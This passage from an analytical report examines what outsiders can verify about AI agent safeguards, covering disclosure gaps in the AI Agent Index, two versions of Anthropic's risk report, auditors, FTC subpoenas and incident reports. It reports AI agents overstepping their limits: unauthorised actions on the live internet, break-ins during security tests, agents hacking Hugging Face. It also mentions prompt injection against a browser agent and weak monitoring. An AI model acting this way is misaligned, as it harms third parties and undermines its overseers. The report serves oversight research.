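| Su and colleagues, talks | Speakers in 138 conference talks | September 2024 to September 2025 | Frameworks such as LangGraph are among the technologies speakers reported |
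| Pan and colleagues, interviews | 20 teams with an agent in production or a pilot | April to November 2025 | 17 wrote their own code and 3 used a framework |
| Pan and colleagues, survey | Builders of deployed agents | July to October 2025 | 61 percent used a framework; 25 percent used LangChain or LangGraph |
| Barbaste and colleagues, source code | 11 harnesses, mostly for coding | July 2026 | None imports a general framework to run its agent |

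The talks show only that some builders use frameworks. Su and colleagues listed the technologies mentioned, with several names garbled in transcription, but didn't count how many systems used each one. Such a list also favours frameworks, because a speaker whose team uses LangGraph will probably put it on a slide, while a team that wrote its own loop has no product to mention. If 17 of 20 speakers had written their own code, the list could still consist entirely of frameworks used by the other three.

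The interviews and the survey gave different results even though they belong to the same study. The figure was 15 percent in the interviews (three of 20 teams) and 61 percent in the survey, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to explain. The researchers recruited the two groups differently. The interviews began at large technology companies, which can afford to write and maintain their own software, while the survey probably reached more people who had learned to build agents with a framework. The survey's figure may be closer to what ordinary developers do, but neither sample can establish a share for all deployed agents.

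The eleven harnesses are a third population. Their makers sell or give away the harness itself, so they have a strong reason to control every part of it. Barbaste and colleagues searched about four million lines of code twice, three months apart, for LangChain, LangGraph and more than a dozen other frameworks. They found two borderline cases, neither of which amounts to building the agent on a framework. Aider can install a framework called LlamaIndex to search its own help pages, and OpenCode uses a library from the company Vercel to communicate with different models. The search didn't cover private copies or extensions that load while the program is running, but the result is convincing for these eleven.

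None of the eleven coding harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined uses a framework, but they also describe another harness, Deep Agents, which LangChain built on the LangGraph framework. They still advise developers not to use frameworks, partly on the basis of the eleven. This is weak support, because they didn't compare agents built with and without frameworks. Their other reason, taken from Anthropic's engineers, is that frameworks can hide the prompts and make faults harder to find. This is plausible, but Anthropic makes a competing product.

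The categories are also merging. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer parts of their harnesses as libraries for other developers. A team that builds on one might tell an interviewer that it wrote its own agent but appear in a survey as a framework user.

These results are therefore compatible. Some speakers and most of the survey's respondents use frameworks, while most of the interviewed teams and the makers of eleven well-known harnesses don't. None of these studies has a sample that could show either that "the industry has standardised on frameworks" or that serious builders avoid them.

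If a speaker names a framework, someone assessing the talk can check its documentation to see which approval and permission features were available, though not whether the team switched them on. If the team wrote its own code, there is usually nothing public to consult. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own code, and the researchers say they are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems.

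## Monitoring and safety testing: what is published and what outsiders were shown

A researcher who reads a harness's source code can see whether it logs each tool call, but not whether anyone looks at the log. Monitoring happens on the company's servers and among its staff, so it is the hardest safeguard for outsiders to check. The safety tests a developer runs before release are similarly hard to check. For both, outsiders depend on what the company publishes and what it shows to invited reviewers, unless a regulator or an accident reveals more.

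### Thirty agents, 45 fields each

The 2025 AI Agent Index, released by Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, records what developers had made public by the end of 2025. It covers 30 products chosen from 95 candidates. Each is general-purpose, can work with little supervision, and has a large audience or a major company behind it. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, including the developer's legal name and the product's emergency stop. They relied on documentation, websites, demos and papers, and didn't test how the agents behaved.

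They also wrote to the companies and gave them four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23 percent responded, and four of 30 made substantive comments, so almost everything in the Index is information the developers had already chosen to publish.

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 fields on safety. That is 56 percent of the safety fields, compared with 8 percent of the others. Developers readily disclose what an agent costs and which tools it can use, but they disclose much less about how they tested it.

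| What the researchers looked for | Result for 30 agents | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 disclosed none | Whether the developer ran tests and kept the results |
| Testing by outsiders | Documented for 3; no information for 23 | Whether outsiders tested the agent in confidence |
| A record of the agent's actions | 10 gave detailed traces with visible reasoning; 6 gave only summarised reasoning | Whether anyone at the company reviews the record |
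| Usage monitoring | 12 offered none, or only a notice when the user reached a limit | Whether the developer watches for harm |
| A way to stop the agent | 20 documented one | How fast it works, and whether it stops one agent or all of them |
| Isolation, such as a sandbox | 9 documented it | Whether it is on by default |

The figure for usage monitoring comes from a field that covers activity tracking and usage patterns. The entry for Claude Code is that the user can see how much context the session has used, meaning how full the model's working memory is. Whether a developer offers that display doesn't show whether it looks for harmful actions, so the 12 agents in that row may still be monitored.

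The total of 135 gaps is also a poor measure of monitoring, because the fields on action records, usage and stopping belong to a different category. One of the eight safety fields covers known security incidents, and an empty entry there may mean that there were none to report. Eight agents had known incidents, so up to 22 of the 135 gaps could be harmless.

A filled field may not contain much either. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but four of the eight entries point to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model, and Opus 4.5 is only one of the models that Claude Code can run. The card covers some agent behaviour, such as misuse of tools, but a test of a model is weak evidence about the permission rules and logs in the harness around it. Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their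 own system cards in their main findings but only two in a case study, so the number depends on what qualifies.

### "None found" and "none"

Staufer and colleagues use "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something is absent. For example, the entry for an emergency stop is "None found" if the manual doesn't mention one and "None" if the developer confirms that the product doesn't have one. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems at the end of 2024 and used "None" or "Unknown" wherever information was missing, so readers could more easily assume that a feature was absent when it was only undocumented.

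Nine agents had documented isolation. If the documents are accurate, between nine and 30 agents have isolation, and between 20 and 30 have a way to be stopped. Narrowing either range requires an assumption about how often a developer with a safeguard would fail to mention it.

How strongly a developer's silence suggests that a safeguard doesn't exist depends on the safeguard. A stop button is nearly useless if users can't find it, so a developer has every reason to tell them about one, and silence is fairly good evidence that it doesn't exist. Users don't need to know about a program that scans their agents' logs for theft, and the developer may prefer that thieves don't know either, so silence about such a program is hardly evidence at all. Similarly, conference speakers are more likely to show an approval prompt that customers will see than an alert that only the security team receives.

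Sometimes the developer doesn't know how closely its agents are watched. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, lets customers build agents with its Breeze product. Customers have to approve actions by default, but they can set up agents to start automatically and run without approval. HubSpot may see only part of what those agents do afterwards, in which case it couldn't say how closely customers watch them. Seven of the 13 business platforms in the Index describe guardrails that customers can add, but don't describe any isolation.

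In the first edition, Casper and colleagues found internal safety evaluations for 7.5 percent of systems and external ones for 9 percent. In the second, internal results were disclosed for about 17 percent of systems, and 10 percent had documented outside testing. The whole difference could come from a change in selection rather than progress, because the first edition included 18 academic projects and the second concentrates on prominent products.

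### Why developers withhold detail

Companies cite a published safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for half of the 30 agents, and have published capability benchmark scores for nine. They have published safety test results for few of them. Staufer and colleagues say this pattern suggests "a weaker form of 'safety-washing'", in which companies publish high-level principles but disclose evidence about risk selectively. They presumably call it weaker because it doesn't require false statements.

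The charge of selective disclosure fits some cases, such as HubSpot, which discloses that a security firm tried to break into Breeze but not the firm's methods or findings. In other cases the charge assumes too much, because a company can disclose selectively only if it has something to disclose. The Index can't distinguish a developer that tested its agent and hid the results from one that never tested it. The developer that never tested may well be more dangerous, but it isn't withholding evidence.

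Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold detail. If a company announces that its monitoring samples one session in fifty, an attacker learns that most sessions go unread. Logs contain customers' private data. Test results may help competitors, and a company that publishes an unflattering error rate invites comparison with rivals that publish none. A public promise about safety can become evidence in a lawsuit if the company fails to keep it.

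These reasons justify keeping some things secret, such as the exact patterns that trigger an alert. They are much less convincing for basic facts like whether a company logs its agents' actions, how long it keeps the logs, and whether a person reads the alerts. Knowing these facts would hardly help an attacker, and a developer that won't disclose them is asking for a good deal of trust.

Companies often have both security and self-interested reasons to withhold the same information. For example, cases where monitoring failed are useful to attackers and embarrassing to the company, so an outsider can't tell from their absence why the company left them out.

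### One risk report in two versions

Outsiders can rarely compare what a company published with what it left out, but outside reviewers from METR could do so for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic let them read its internal version. METR had previously seen redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

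The public version of the report is much more detailed than any talk. It runs to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. In an appendix on monitoring its internal use of models, Anthropic distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines records after an agent has acted, from measures that can block an action, such as sandboxes and classifiers. A speaker who says "we monitor our agents" could mean either.

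Anthropic also volunteered some embarrassing facts. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months. It downgraded the verdict it had published in February, which had been too favourable because the company didn't know the filters were off. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another admission, about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

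In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards or training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

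Published examples can mislead readers even if every one is true. Suppose a company has records of 20 cases of an agent misbehaving, and its monitoring caught 12 of them. If the company publishes ten cases, including eight that were caught, a reader will think the monitoring catches 80 percent when it caught 60 percent. These numbers are invented, and Jurkovic and colleagues don't accuse Anthropic of choosing examples to look good. Some of the withheld examples may have been the most useful to anyone trying to evade the monitoring.

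The review also drew only on the internal report, so it compared two documents written by the same company, and Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight. They had no logs to search and didn't try to evade the monitoring, so it could be better or worse than either document suggests. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

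This case shows that an account of monitoring can be long, detailed and self-critical and still leave too favourable an impression, because a company that admits some weaknesses may still omit others. One case can't show how often companies publish flattering accounts, or how flattering those accounts are. The finding matters for talks because a speaker with forty minutes has to leave out far more than Anthropic did in 186 pages, and almost nobody in the audience will see the longer version.

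The two versions also differ on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In the internal version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. The published sentence matches the central estimate but omits the possibility that the true figure was above two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both differences come from the same report, so the second doesn't independently confirm a general pattern.

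Giving evaluators greater access doesn't always give the public more to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The November assessment therefore offers a better-informed opinion than the uncensored October review, which was based on one document, but readers can't see most of the evidence behind the assessment.

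### Auditors

Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made a voluntary commitment to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

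An auditor with proper access could answer questions that can't be answered from any talk. She could compare the log with payment records to see whether the log omits any actions, plant a harmless imitation of a forbidden action and time how long someone takes to respond, or ask how many of last month's alerts a person opened. None of this requires publishing the detection rules. But the companies choose the auditors, and how much the public learns may depend on the auditors' contracts.

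An auditor also needs a claim precise enough to test, such as "a member of staff reviews every alert about deleted customer data within an hour" rather than "we monitor our agents". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra works for METR but writes in a personal capacity. The objection is strongest for predictions about whether a future model might escape human control. Claims about logs and alerts are much easier to write down and test, so auditors could sensibly begin with monitoring.

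The independence of outside evaluators is a harder problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

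These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but it has published conclusions critical of Anthropic. In a review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's access has also widened. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would get nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Gyges's point about revocation still stands, since a company that grants access can end it.

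Other companies have also let evaluators in. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from agents that the companies use internally. These are all large AI developers, and none of the arrangements covers a bank or insurer that builds an agent on one of their models and then sends an engineer to speak about it at a conference.

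### Subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, so a company can't simply decline it as it could a researcher's letter. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

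The FTC polices deceptive business practices, so its investigators have a reason to compare a company's public statements about a safeguard with its staff's internal messages. In the Presto case, another regulator made that comparison and found that workers were entering orders the company had described as automated. Messages about monitoring could show that a team had turned off an alert because it fired too often, or that nobody had read a log for months.

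The public may never see such material. Regulators usually keep an investigation confidential unless it ends in a lawsuit or settlement, which makes public only the facts relevant to the law. If the FTC closes the case without action, that won't prove that the companies' monitoring works.

### Incident reports

When an agent does damage, the victim or an outsider who was running the model can report it, whether or not the company wants them to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported on 4 August. While the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

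Outside security researchers can also show that a protection is missing or inadequate. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation of a sandbox for Comet, Perplexity's agent that operates a web browser. That alone didn't show that Comet lacked one. But researchers then showed that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a malicious web page make an agent carry out commands. They could do this because anyone can try Comet. When outsiders can't try an internal agent, the absence of reported failures is much weaker evidence that its protections work.

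A company's own incident report is still self-description, but the company has to account for something that happened. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the test environment, and a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

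The July account was incomplete, apparently by honest mistake, and Anthropic found the gap while preparing for an outside review, before the reviewers had read anything. An audit might improve a company's records in the same way, even if the auditor publishes nothing. Anthropic had deliberately turned off its usual security safeguards for these tests, so the incidents are poor evidence about monitoring in its products, though they are better evidence about how well the company can search its own logs.

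Outside investigators may get closer to the events. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. According to the report's redaction statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the investigators noted it.

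For someone studying monitoring, the most useful part of any incident report is the timing. The report should say when the harmful action happened, when the first alert came, if there was one, and when a person first read it. A company can have complete logs and still take too long to read them. The transcripts of Anthropic's January incident existed for at least six months before anyone at the company recognised what was in them.
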